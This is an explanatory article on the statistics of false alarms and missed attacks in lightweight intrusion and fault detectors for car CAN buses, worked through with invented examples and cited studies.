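# False alarms and missed attacks in lightweight detectors for road vehicles

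## Detectors in vehicles and the two ways they err

A modern car contains dozens of small computers called electronic control units (ECUs). They run the engine, brakes, airbags and audio system, and they exchange short messages over shared wiring. An intruder who reaches that wiring can send messages too, and sensors can fail or drift. Researchers have therefore proposed detectors, which are programs that monitor the messages or sensor readings and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. A lightweight detector is small and fast enough to run on the vehicle's own limited hardware. A detector can err by raising an alarm over harmless input (a false alarm) or by raising none during an attack (a missed attack).

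### The CAN bus and its frames

The wiring in question is usually the Controller Area Network, or CAN bus. The company Bosch released the standard in 1986, and according to Serag, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 150 papers on CAN security, all vehicles now contain it. The bus is a pair of wires, and every unit on it receives whatever any other unit sends. One message is a frame. Bosch's *CAN Specification Version 2.0* (1991) lays down these fields, in this order, for a standard data frame:

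| Field | Bits | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Start of frame | 1 | Lets all units synchronise |
| Identifier | 11 | Names the content and sets the priority |
| Remote transmission request | 1 | Separates a data frame from a request for data |
| Control field | 6 | Four bits give the number of data bytes (the length code); two are reserved |
| Data field (the payload) | 0 to 64 | Up to eight bytes of content |
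| Checksum field | 16 | A 15-bit checksum and a delimiter |
| Acknowledgement | 2 | Receivers overwrite the first bit to confirm receipt |
| End of frame | 7 | Closes the frame |

CAN's extended format has a 29-bit identifier. Newer versions of CAN carry longer payloads, but the experiments on classical CAN all use payloads of at most eight bytes.

The identifier describes what the data mean (engine speed, say) and is not an address. Each receiving unit uses it to decide whether to act on the frame. Any unit may transmit when the bus is free. If two start at once, the frame with the lower identifier goes through and the other unit tries again afterwards, as CAN in Automation's *Controller Area Network classic (CAN CC)* explains. By convention each identifier belongs to one unit, but the protocol does not enforce this. *Deep Defence on Wheels* (Khandelwal and Shreejith, 2026) gives the example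 of the infotainment unit sending a frame about stopping the engine, which the other units would accept as valid.

Ghadi and Mohd (2026), in *Learning-Based Intrusion Detection Systems for In-Vehicle CAN Networks*, note that the checksum catches random transmission errors but not deliberate changes. Its formula is public, so a unit that sends forged data can also send the matching checksum. An attacker does not need to be in the car. Ghadi and Mohd report that in 2015 Miller and Valasek reached the internal network of an unmodified Jeep Cherokee through its wireless entertainment system.

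Other networks usually guard against forged messages with a cryptographic code that only the true sender can compute. On CAN, that code has to share eight bytes with the data. Serag and colleagues list ways to work within this limit: spreading the code over several frames, which adds traffic to the bus; putting it in the identifier or unused fields; sending it in a later frame, so that the proof arrives after the message; or having one central unit check everything. They conclude that CAN is easier to secure than is commonly thought. Detectors are thus one defence among several, attractive mainly because a manufacturer can add one to the bus without rebuilding every unit on it.

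A payload usually contains several values. Longari, Cerracchio and colleagues (2025) call these values signals in *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation*, and note that manufacturers often keep the signals' positions secret. Many detectors therefore read the raw bytes as numbers from 0 to 255, without information about which bytes represent, for example, a temperature. An input channel is any single input that a detector reads, whether a byte, a signal or a sensor.

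### Four kinds of detector

An intrusion detection system (IDS) looks for attacks in network traffic. The most direct design is a classifier that judges each frame without using earlier ones. Khandelwal and Shreejith, for example, split the ten bytes of each frame's identifier and payload into 20 four-bit numbers and feed them to a small neural network with about 6,200 adjustable parameters. The output is "normal" or the name of an attack type from the training data, such as flooding or forged engine speed. Because the network learned from labelled attacks, it has no category for a new one, which Khandelwal and Shreejith identify as the weakness of the whole approach. Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, study a simpler version that takes only the eight payload bytes as input, without the identifier or timing.

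Other detectors learn only what normal traffic looks like. A predictive model forecasts the next message from the previous ones. An autoencoder compresses its input into a shorter code and then tries to rebuild the original from it. Both do well on traffic like their training data and badly on anything else, so a large error can serve as a warning. Longari and colleagues call the gap between the model's output and the real message the anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The second detector of Khandelwal and Shreejith works this way. It takes 100 successive identifiers, rebuilds them and counts the wrong bits. The threshold, set on harmless traffic from each car, is 68 wrong bits for a Hyundai Sonata and 49 for a Chevrolet Spark. Because this detector reads only identifiers, it can miss an attack that alters payloads but leaves the sequence of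 identifiers intact.

A consistency check compares two or more sensors that should agree and raises an alarm if the difference between their readings stays above some limit. For example, the wheel sensors might report 80 km/h while the satellite receiver reports 30. The difference alone is not enough to identify which reading is wrong, and both sensors may be working, since wheels spinning on ice produce the same gap. A more thorough check needs a model of how the car moves, and Serag and colleagues consider modelling the full system a difficult problem with many variables.

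Runtime monitors watch a driving system while it runs and warn when its output may be unsafe, whether or not anyone is attacking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign recogniser in a car built for the European market. If the car meets a Chinese sign, the recogniser can only label it as one of the signs it was trained on. One method in the review uses the probability a model assigns to its top prediction, and a monitor using this method would warn when that probability drops too low. The monitor can be part of the recogniser, which saves computing, or a separate program wrapped around it, which is more independent but takes more computing.

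### What "lightweight" means

The term "lightweight" has no agreed cutoff. *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks* (2026), which concerns industrial networks and not cars, gives 250 to 500 kilobytes as the commonly cited memory budget for machine learning on very small devices. The detectors it compares need between 4.7 and 39.9 kilobytes. *FedLiTeCAN* (2025) also uses the term for a CAN detector of 0.40 megabytes, about ten times the size of the largest of those.

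For computing time the bus sets the pace. A busy CAN bus carries over 2,000 frames a second on average, according to Khandelwal and Shreejith, so a detector that judges every frame in turn has about half a millisecond for each. A detector that works on windows also has to wait for its window to fill, and 100 frames at that rate take 50 milliseconds. (The paper puts the wait at 1 millisecond for a full bus with 10,000 frames a second. The division gives 10.)

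The third way to save memory and computation is to use fewer inputs, since each additional channel adds parameters to store and multiplications per frame. One of the designs above leaves out identifiers, and another leaves out payloads.

Vehicles need lightweight detectors because control units have little memory and processing power, most of which already goes to controlling the car. Energy use also matters if a manufacturer wants detectors on many units at once. A larger model on a remote server would avoid these limits, but its alarm would depend on a radio link and arrive late, possibly after the brakes or engine had acted on the forged frame.

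Claims that a detector is lightweight deserve some suspicion. Ghadi and Mohd, who surveyed learning-based CAN detectors from 2019 to 2025, call a detector lightweight only if its paper supports the claim, for instance with a parameter count, a memory footprint or a discussion of embedded hardware. They do not accept running times from a desktop computer as proof of real-time operation. Their standard for "real-time" is still low, because a paper can meet it by explicitly stating that its detector can run in real time.

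### Counting the errors

Take an invented test of 10,000 frames, of which 100 belong to an attack. Sorting the frames by what they were and what the detector did gives a table known as a confusion matrix:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack frames | 40 (caught, TP) | 60 (missed, FN) | 100 |
| Harmless frames | 40 (false alarms, FP) | 9,860 (passed, TN) | 9,900 |

The abbreviations stand for true and false positives and negatives. The detector got 9,900 of 10,000 frames right, an accuracy of 99%. It also missed most of the attack, and half of its alarms were false. Now replace it with a program that never raises an alarm at all. That program gets the 9,900 harmless frames right and the 100 attack frames wrong, so its accuracy is 99% too. The other measures tell the two apart:

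| Measure | Formula | Detector | No alarms ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all frames | 99% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.4% | 0% |
| Miss rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 60% | 100% |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 50% | undefined |
| F1 score | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.44 | 0 |
| Matthews coefficient | see below | 0.44 | 0 by convention |

Precision is the share of alarms that are real. It depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how common attacks are among everything the detector examines, and both error rates move with the choice of threshold. The F1 score combines precision with the share of attack frames caught, and a high value requires both to be high. The Matthews correlation coefficient uses all four cells:

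$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP \cdot TN - FP \cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

The Matthews coefficient runs from −1 (every frame wrong) through 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (every frame right). It agrees with F1 in this example, but the two can differ because F1 leaves out the harmless frames that passed correctly. F1 can therefore overstate a detector's performance when most of the test data are attacks. If 9,000 of the 10,000 frames were attacks and a program raised an alarm on every frame, its F1 would be 0.95. Its Matthews coefficient would be set to 0 by convention, because the formula divides zero by zero when a program never gives one of the two answers.

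Normal frames commonly far outnumber attack frames. In the recordings that Hossain and Moriano use, the attack that forges the engine coolant temperature accounts for 88 of 58,020 frames. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.8% accurate on these data.

A low false-alarm rate per frame can still mean frequent alarms. At 2,000 frames a second, a rate of 0.4% produces eight false alarms every second. The miss rate per frame also differs from the miss rate per attack, because an attack often runs to hundreds of frames. A detector that misses 60% of attack frames may still catch every attack, but if the missed frames are all the frames of one kind of attack, it misses that kind entirely.

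### Unfamiliar inputs and altered inputs

A detector can receive unusual input even when nobody is attacking the vehicle. An input is out of distribution when it is unlike the data used to train the detector and set its threshold. Hodge and colleagues list typical causes, such as a sensor mounting that wears and begins to vibrate, a camera whose angle has changed, more rain or fog than the designers planned for, and a car built for American roads and imported to Britain. On the CAN bus, a new variant of a model with another engine or extra equipment may send identifiers and values that the training cars never produced. The separate thresholds for the Sonata and the Spark illustrate that normal traffic differs between cars.

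Hodge and colleagues distinguish several ways in which data can shift, and two of them match the two errors fairly well. In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same ($p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not). A harmless frame from a new engine is still harmless, but the detector has seen few or no harmless frames like it, so a false alarm is likely. In a label shift, the mix of classes changes, for example because a new class appears. For a classifier of frames, that could be a new type of attack, which the classifier may well label as normal.

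An adversarial perturbation, by contrast, is a small change to an input, computed to make the model err. An adversary can alter harmless input so that the detector raises an alarm, called an induced false alarm, or alter an attack so that the detector misses it, called evasion. Success depends partly on what the adversary knows. Longari and colleagues distinguish an attacker with full knowledge of the detector from one who has only its training data and one who has neither. The last two must build a substitute model and hope that perturbations that work against it also work against the original.

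The numbers on the channel may not show whether a disturbance is accidental or deliberate. A coolant reading that sticks at 215 and one that moves from 90 to 93 both appear only as bytes. How to test for a disturbance depends on how it was chosen. Weather and worn mountings disturb readings regardless of the detector's weak spots, so a large and varied sample of real conditions gives a fair estimate of the harm. Because an adversary looks for those weak spots, an average over ordinary conditions gives no assurance about the worst small change available.

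### What counts as a false alarm

To compute any of these measures, someone must first decide which inputs are attacks. This is less obvious when a sensor is faulty. For example, a corroded plug might make a wheel-speed signal drop to zero at 100 km/h and set off the intrusion detector. The alarm is false because nobody is attacking the car, but it is also useful because something is wrong with the car.

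An alarm is false when the event that the detector is meant to find is absent. The alarm over the corroded plug is therefore false if it comes from an attack detector, but the same alarm from a fault detector on the same wire would be correct. The distinction matters because the response depends on the type of event. A fault calls for a warning lamp and a fallback value. Serag and colleagues describe systems that respond to attacks by destroying a suspicious frame while it is still on the wire, and Khandelwal and Shreejith warn that false alarms in such a system can remove enough genuine messages to disable a critical function.

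The false-alarm rate of a runtime monitor also depends on which event its designers chose to count. Suppose a monitor warns in thick fog, but the sign recogniser still reads every sign correctly. The warning is a false alarm if the monitor is meant to detect unsafe output, but not if it is meant to detect unfamiliar input. Two monitors that behave identically can therefore have quite different reported false-alarm rates.

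Induced false alarms are hard to classify because someone has tampered with the frame. Experiments count the alarm as false because the frame was harmless before the change and the change was small. Hossain and Moriano count this way but do not claim that the altered frame still means the same thing to the car, so some alarms counted as false may be correct.

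## Why one disturbed input channel can trip an accurate detector

Many detectors combine all their input channels into one anomaly score, so a large deviation in a single channel can push the score over the threshold even when every other channel is normal. A hypothetical detector with eight channels shows how large the deviation has to be. Its percentages are calculated, not measured.

### One shifted channel among eight

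The detector first standardises each channel: it subtracts the channel's mean in the training data and divides by the standard deviation. Assume that on harmless input each standardised reading $z_i$ follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently of the other seven. The anomaly score is the sum of the squares:

$$S = z_1^2 + z_2^2 + \dots + z_8^2$$

On harmless input, this sum follows a chi-squared distribution with eight degrees of freedom. Its mean is 8, and a threshold of 26.12 gives a false alarm on 0.1% of these readings.

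If one channel shifts by four standard deviations and the other seven stay the same, its average contribution to the score rises from 1 to 17, which is the square of the shift plus the ordinary variation. The average score rises from 8 to 24, just under the threshold. Normal noise then pushes the score over the threshold about 37% of the time, more than 350 times the false-alarm rate without the shift.

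Four standard deviations can be a small physical change. If the coolant temperature stayed close to 90 °C throughout the training recordings, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, then 96 °C is four deviations out. Some harmless mistakes cause far larger shifts. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that assumes Celsius in a system that uses Fahrenheit. A coolant temperature of 90 °C would then be reported as 194, which this detector would score as a shift of almost 70 deviations.

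A clean test set would not reveal the problem, because it contains few or no such readings. If one harmless reading in a hundred had a four-deviation shift once the car was on the road, the overall false-alarm rate would be about 0.47%, nearly five times the rate in the test.

Scores like the one in the invented example are common. *Root-KGD* (2024), a paper on diagnosing industrial faults, describes Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error as widely used. T² is the same sum of squares, adjusted for channels that vary together. The squared prediction error sums the squared differences between the readings and a model's reconstruction of them. One bad channel can account for most of either score.

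### Using the largest channel, or capping them all

The designer could replace the sum with the largest absolute deviation in any single channel. Keeping the false-alarm rate at 0.1% then requires a threshold of about 3.84 standard deviations. The shifted channel would cause even more false alarms, since a channel centred on 4 exceeds that threshold more often than not. The detector would also be worse at catching an attack that moves every channel a little, because no single channel stands out.

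Another option is to keep the sum but cap each channel's contribution at 9. With the threshold still at 26.12, one disturbed channel can then trigger an alarm only if the other seven add up to more than 17, which rarely happens on harmless input. The table shows the share of readings that raise an alarm under each rule.

| Change to the input | Sum of squares | Largest channel | Capped sum |
|---|---|---|---|
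| None | 0.1% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| One channel by 4 deviations | 37% | 57% | 1.2% |
| One channel by 6 deviations | 94% | 98% | 1.3% |
| All eight channels by 1.5 deviations | 45% | 7.5% | 40% |

The capped sum looks clearly better if the shifted channel is a broken sensor. If an attacker forged that channel, however, the 1.2% alarm rate is the detection rate, and the detector misses almost 99% of attack readings. A larger forgery is barely easier to catch, because the cap holds the alarm rate at about 1.3% for a shift of any size. The cap also reduces the false-alarm rate on clean data, so the designer could lower the threshold a little, but that would raise alarms from both faults and attacks.

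A better score would not solve this problem. If a fault and an attack shift the same channel by the same amount, the eight readings have the same distribution in both cases, and so does any score computed from them. The false-alarm rate under the fault must therefore equal the detection rate under the attack. To tell the fault from the attack, a detector needs more information, such as a reading from a second sensor for the same quantity or evidence of which unit sent the frame.

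A detector that keeps only the sum is even worse off, because the shifts affect the sum's distribution only through the total of their squares. One channel shifted by 4 gives a total of 16, and so do eight channels shifted by about 1.41 each. Both cases raise an alarm 37% of the time and can't be told apart from the score, although the eight separate readings would usually make the difference obvious.

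Some designs therefore keep each sensor's error for use after the alarm. *Autoencoder based Anomaly Detection and Explained Fault Localization in Industrial Cooling Systems* (2022) applies a threshold to the total error over all sensors, then ranks the sensors by their individual errors. *Hybrid deep fault detection and isolation* (2019) divides each signal's error by the 99.9th percentile of that signal's errors on healthy data, which keeps a naturally noisy signal from always ranking first. An engineer can use the ranking to decide which sensor to check first, but a top-ranked wheel-speed sensor could be broken or its readings could be forged.

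### Decision trees

A decision tree classifies a frame by a chain of comparisons, each between one channel and a fixed split value. Suppose one comparison checks whether the third byte is at most 127. A frame with 127 in that byte and an otherwise identical frame with 128 go down different branches, which may end in different answers. Changing the 128 to 255 makes no further difference unless a later comparison uses the same byte. In the summed score, by contrast, a tiny change in the input can only change the score slightly.

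A decision tree can split only where its training data varied. If a byte was 0 in every training frame, no comparison uses it, and the tree gives the same answer whatever value that byte takes. An unfamiliar value there cannot cause a false alarm, but an attack that changes only that byte goes unnoticed. A random forest, which takes a vote among many trees, is somewhat steadier because a change in one byte has to cross splits in enough trees to change the majority. That protection is weak if most of the trees rely on the same byte.

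All of this follows from how trees are built, but experiments are needed to measure how often a small change flips a trained detector's decision. Researchers have run such experiments on CAN data for both trees and neural networks.

### Neural networks far from their training data

Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers that use ReLUs become arbitrarily confident if the input moves far enough from the training data.

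1. A ReLU network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides. Inside each region the class scores are a linear function of the input, $f(x) = Vx + a$.
2. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so the path cannot leave one and come back to it later. As there are only finitely many, the path eventually enters one region and stays there.
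3. From then on every class score is a straight line in $\alpha$. The class with the steepest line pulls ahead of the others without limit, and the softmax function, which converts scores into probabilities, gives it a probability approaching 1.

With two classes, the leading one has probability $1/(1+e^{-d})$, where $d$ is its lead. Leads of 2, 4 and 8 give 88%, 98% and 99.97%. The only condition is that no two rows of $V$ are identical within a region, which Hein and colleagues consider very weak. The winning class depends on slopes fitted to training data from elsewhere in the input space, so an intrusion detector could assign a probability near 1 to either an attack or normal traffic.

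The proof assumes that inputs can grow without limit, but a byte cannot exceed 255. Hein and colleagues tested the effect of a similar limit on images. They scaled up random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident, then clipped it to the permitted range of pixel values. Across four image datasets, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the clipped images. So limiting the input range gives little protection, at least when every pixel changes at once.

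*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) comes closer to the case of one disturbed channel, because it lets a single input grow and holds the others fixed. The network's confidence again settles at a fixed level, and under slightly stronger conditions all the probability goes to one class. Averaging several networks does not fix this, because the four common uncertainty measures analysed in the paper also settle at fixed values, whereas a useful warning would keep rising. The main condition is that every input affects every class score in the final region. The paper also notes that the argument does not cover discrete inputs, which cannot grow without limit. Raw CAN bytes are discrete, so the theorem is a reason to worry about them but does not prove that they cause the same problem.

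An experiment on hospital records gives the worry some support. Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, trained models on 588 numerical features to predict which intensive-care patients would die. They then multiplied one randomly chosen feature by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 and checked whether the models became less certain. Most of the classifiers became more certain, to the point that their uncertainty separated corrupted records from clean ones worse than a coin toss would. An autoencoder and a related statistical model did notice the corruption, as did two of the classifiers. (A byte cannot grow ten-thousandfold, so the smaller factors are the relevant ones for CAN.)

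However, *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that as inputs move away from the training data, predictions often drift towards a constant, close to the best guess the network could make without any input. For an intrusion detector trained mostly on normal frames, that guess would be "normal", so the likely error would be a missed attack rather than a false alarm. The finding need not contradict Hein and colleagues' theorem, which concerns a limit that real disturbances may never approach. The theory does not establish which behaviour a given CAN detector will show.

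### Autoencoders

An autoencoder learns how its input channels normally move together, so one disturbed channel breaks the pattern and raises the anomaly score. The disturbance also corrupts the short code from which the model rebuilds all the channels, so the error spreads to undisturbed channels.

The eight channels in the running example were assumed to be independent, but they might instead rise and fall together, for example if they all followed the car's speed. The simplest autoencoder for such data compresses the eight readings to their average and reconstructs every channel as that average. If one channel shifts by 4, the average moves by 0.5, so the shifted channel is 3.5 away from its reconstruction and each of the seven healthy channels is off by 0.5.

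The faulty channel has the largest error in that case, but this isn't always so. For example, one channel might normally be three times another. If both are at 0 and a fault adds 10 to the first, the model rebuilds the pair as 9 and 3, the closest point that fits the pattern. The faulty channel then has an error of 1 and the healthy one an error of 3. Engineers call this smearing. *PCA Methods and Evidence Based Filtering for Robust Aircraft Sensor Fault Diagnosis* (2022) confirms that the usual ranking of errors is not guaranteed to identify the right sensor, even when only one is faulty.

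There are several remedies. The aircraft paper calculates, for each sensor, how much the total error would fall if that sensor's reading were corrected. This reliably identifies a single faulty sensor. ARCANA, a method that *Enabling Predictive Maintenance in District Heating Substations* (2025) applies to heating equipment, searches for a correction to as few inputs as possible that makes the whole reading easy to rebuild. It assumes that a fault disturbs only a few inputs. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) changes the training so that the channels mix less, and reaches 83% accuracy on single faults.

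In a detector for city buses in Niterói, Brazil, the rainfall channel caused extra alarms in rainy hours. Germano and Campelo (2026), in *Detecting bus delays and service anomalies in Niterói*, trained an autoencoder on 12 channels describing each trip, such as speed, time of day and hourly rainfall. On the version of their data with the loosest quality filters, the detector flagged 11.7% of trips in rainy hours and 4.4% in dry ones. When they retrained it without the rainfall channel, the figures became 5.1% and 5.0%. An apparent citywide disruption on 23 March also disappeared without that channel. This is a slow detector for public transport, not an intrusion detector, but the comparison is unusually clean because removing one channel removed the effect.

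The autoencoder's characteristic miss occurs when all the channels shift together, rather than one alone. In the running example, shifting all eight channels by 100 also moves their average by 100, so the model rebuilds every reading perfectly and the error is zero. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that every linear autoencoder has such blind directions, along which an input can move arbitrarily far from the training data without increasing the error. They prove the same for a simple ReLU autoencoder and find similar regions in experiments with more complicated ones. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) also describes an opposite failure, in which the model loses some directions of normal variation. Harmless readings along those directions would presumably get large errors and set off alarms.

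### Are small models with few inputs more exposed?

The calculation can be repeated with other numbers of channels, each time with the threshold reset for a 0.1% false-alarm rate on clean input:

| Channels | Threshold on the sum | Alarm rate when one channel shifts by 4 | Alarm rate × channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13.82 | 66% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 26.12 | 37% | 3.0 |
| 32 | 62.49 | 11% | 3.4 |

With fewer channels, each one matters more, so a given disturbance is more likely to trip the detector. But a detector with 32 channels has 16 times as many channels that can fail as a detector with two. If every channel is equally likely to fail, and failures are rare enough to come one at a time, the expected number of false alarms from faults is proportional to the last column, which is higher for the larger detector. Having few inputs is therefore a disadvantage against an adversary, who needs only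 one channel and can choose it, but it can be an advantage against random faults. This holds for independent channels and a plain sum of squares, and other designs may behave differently.

Extra channels can also help by serving as checks on each other, a benefit the sum does not capture. A network does not automatically learn to use them this way. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) found in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* that one attacked input can outweigh two clean ones.

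It is less clear whether having fewer parameters makes the problem worse when the inputs are held fixed. A small network has less capacity to learn how channels constrain each other, which should make it easier to disrupt. But it also has fewer regions, and so fewer abrupt changes in its output. Neither argument is supported by measurements, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to ReLU networks of any size, so it does not settle the question.

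### Can a second detector catch the altered inputs?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that building a check to reject altered input is nearly as hard as building a classifier that labels such input correctly. Adding a check and leaving the classifier unchanged is therefore a harder repair than it seems.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can also answer "rejected". Such a detector is robust at distance $\epsilon$ on a given input if it labels the unaltered input correctly and, for every altered version within $\epsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects. The theorem states that any such detector can be turned into an ordinary classifier, without a reject option, that is robust at distance $\epsilon/2$ with no more errors. The new classifier runs the detector on the possibly altered input and keeps the label if the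 detector gives one. If the detector rejects, the classifier searches all the inputs within $\epsilon/2$ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that input's label.

The search always finds an input the detector accepts, because the original is accepted and lies within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input. The input it finds is also within $\epsilon/2$ of the altered input, and therefore within $\epsilon$ of the original. The detector never accepts an input with a wrong label within that distance, so the label is correct. For the same reason, a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also proves a converse, that a classifier robust at $\epsilon/2$ gives a detector robust at $\epsilon$.

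The search is far too slow to run on images, so the result mainly serves to test whether a detector's claimed accuracy is plausible. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors of altered images, and the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. One detector's claimed robust accuracy was 75% at a distance of 2.9. By the theorem, that implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at half the distance, 1.45, where the best real classifier reached 30%. The most likely explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against a few fixed attacks, not against an adversary who adapts to the detector.

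The theorem holds for any true measure of distance, including the number of altered bytes. A detector that handles any change to two of a frame's eight bytes would therefore yield a classifier that handles any change to one. The search is even feasible here, at least offline, because a frame has only 8 × 255 = 2,040 one-byte variants. A claim to detect all two-byte alterations of CAN frames therefore deserves as much suspicion as a claim to classify frames correctly despite any one-byte alteration.

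The result shows only that robust detection is about as hard as robust classification at half the distance, not that it is impossible. It does not hold for distance measures that violate the triangle inequality, such as the size of a patch stuck onto an image. Tramèr's definition counts rejecting an altered input as a success. But if the altered frame was harmless and the rejection raises an alarm in the car, the alarm is false. An attacker could therefore trigger false alarms at will, even in a detector that met the definition perfectly.

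## How the threshold trades false alarms against missed attacks

The eight-channel detector raised an alarm when its score passed 26.12. Lowering the threshold would catch more attacks but cause more false alarms. The best threshold depends on how common attacks are, how much harm each kind of error does and what the car does when an alarm goes off.

### The ROC curve

The table shows the calculated effect of moving the threshold when an attacker forges one of the eight channels and shifts it by four standard deviations. The calculation assumes 2,000 readings a second, to match a busy CAN bus.

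| Threshold | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Attack readings caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.36 | 10% | 200 a second | 90% |
| 20.09 | 1% | 20 a second | 64% |
| 26.12 | 0.1% | 2 a second | 37% |
| 31.83 | 0.01% | 1 every 5 seconds | 18% |
| 37.33 | 0.001% | 1 every 50 seconds | 8% |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of attacks caught against the false-alarm rate. It starts where the detector never raises an alarm (both rates are 0) and ends where it always does (both are 1). A detector that raises alarms at random lies on the straight line between those points, so a useful detector has to lie above that line.

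A common summary is the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random attack reading scores higher than a random harmless one. Here the area is 0.96, close to the maximum of 1, but nearly all of it comes from false-alarm rates that no driver would tolerate. Even limiting false alarms to one a minute requires a rate of 1 in 120,000. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, rates at or below that fit into a strip less than a thousandth of a millimetre across. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, therefore cuts the horizontal axis off at 5% in one plot and at 0.01% in another.

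The far left end is also the hardest part to measure. Hossain and Moriano's test set has 450,554 harmless frames, which a busy bus carries in less than four minutes. To show with 95% confidence that a detector raises less than one false alarm an hour, a tester needs about three hours of harmless traffic with no alarms, and more if errors cluster.

### The cost rule

Let $q$ be the probability that a reading comes from an attack, given everything the detector has seen. A false alarm costs $C_F$ and a miss costs $C_M$, both measured against the cost of the right decision. Raising an alarm then has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_F$, and staying silent has an expected cost of $qC_M$. The alarm is the cheaper choice when

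$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \frac{C_F}{C_M}$$

The left side is the odds of an attack. By Bayes' theorem, these odds equal the odds before the reading arrived multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the reading is under attack than in harmless traffic. If $\pi$ is the base rate, the rule becomes

$$\frac{P(x \mid \text{attack})}{P(x \mid \text{harmless})} > \frac{C_F}{C_M} \cdot \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

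If the score ranks readings by their likelihood ratio, the likelihood ratio at the threshold is also the slope of the ROC curve at that point. When attacks are rare, the right side of the equation is usually large, so the best threshold is at the left end of the curve, where the curve is steepest.

The cost of a false alarm depends on the response, and so does the cost of a miss, because $C_M$ includes only the harm that the response would have prevented. The cost ratios below are invented, and the last column assumes that one frame in a million is malicious.

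| Response | $C_F : C_M$ | Probability of attack needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log the event | 1 : 100,000 | 0.001% | 10 |
| Warn the driver | 1 : 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Limit a function | 1 : 20 | 4.8% | 50,000 |
| Stop the car | 1 : 2 | 33% | 500,000 |

A designer can set several thresholds on one score and reserve the drastic responses for the highest. Weak evidence is enough to trigger a log entry, because an unnecessary entry does almost no harm. Stopping the car on a motorway requires stronger evidence, because it could cause a crash, which makes a false alarm nearly as bad as an attack.

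Even logging alarms costs money when there are enough of them. PlaxidityX's *IDS False Positives* (2025) estimates the extra cost of false alarms at $1.5 to $2.3 million for 500,000 vehicles over 15 years, or about $3 to $5 per vehicle, assuming that 80% of alarms are false. The company sells a competing detector, and the costs it lists for data and analysts' time total at least $2.75 million, which is more than its own estimate.

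The rule also treats each alarm separately, although earlier alarms affect how drivers respond to later ones. A driver who only has to glance at the dashboard after the first false warning may, after a hundred of them, ignore a real one.

### The base-rate argument

Axelsson applied Bayes' theorem to a hypothetical office network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, give a base rate of 2 in 100,000. The share of alarms that are real is

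$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi)f}$$

where $d$ is the share of attacks caught and $f$ is the false-alarm rate. With $f$ at 1 in 100,000, a perfect detection rate makes 66% of alarms real. A detection rate of 70% still makes 58% of them real, so catching fewer attacks changes the answer only slightly. False alarms matter far more. Axelsson groups the records into 100,000 events of ten records each, and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 then produces 100 false alarms a day. At most 2% of alarms are real in that case, even if the detector catches both intrusions.

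Axelsson found no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer will tolerate. Studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that most people would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false. Several of the detectors he reviewed had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times his target, although a few came close to it.

In one evaluation that Axelsson reviewed, detection rates fell sharply when the testers introduced new attacks, but false alarms did not rise. He suspected that this was because the harmless traffic had not changed, so the evaluation did not test how the detectors handled new but harmless behaviour. He could not check because US export restrictions prevented him from getting the data.

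### The same calculation for a CAN bus

Hossain and Moriano tested an extra-trees detector, which takes a vote among randomised decision trees, on unaltered frames. It caught 88.7% of the 14,899 attack frames and raised 929 false alarms in 450,554 harmless frames, a false alarm rate of 0.21%. At 2,000 frames a second, that rate means about four false alarms every second.

The frame rate is plausible because *can-fp* (2024), a study of false alarms in vehicle detectors, equates a false-alarm rate of 0.00001 with about ten false alarms every ten minutes, which implies roughly 1,700 frames a second. At that frame rate, the extra-trees detector would still raise more than three false alarms a second.

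If one frame in a million is malicious, the detector will on average catch 0.887 attack frames and raise about 2,062 false alarms per million frames, so about one alarm in 2,300 will be real. In the test, 93% of the same detector's alarms were real because 3.2% of the frames were malicious.

One malicious frame in a million is probably an overestimate for ordinary cars, because it would mean one attack every 1,400 hours of driving if each attack consisted of 10,000 malicious frames. Malicious frames also come in bursts, so the average rate doesn't describe any particular minute. In almost every hour all the alarms are false, but during an attack many are real.

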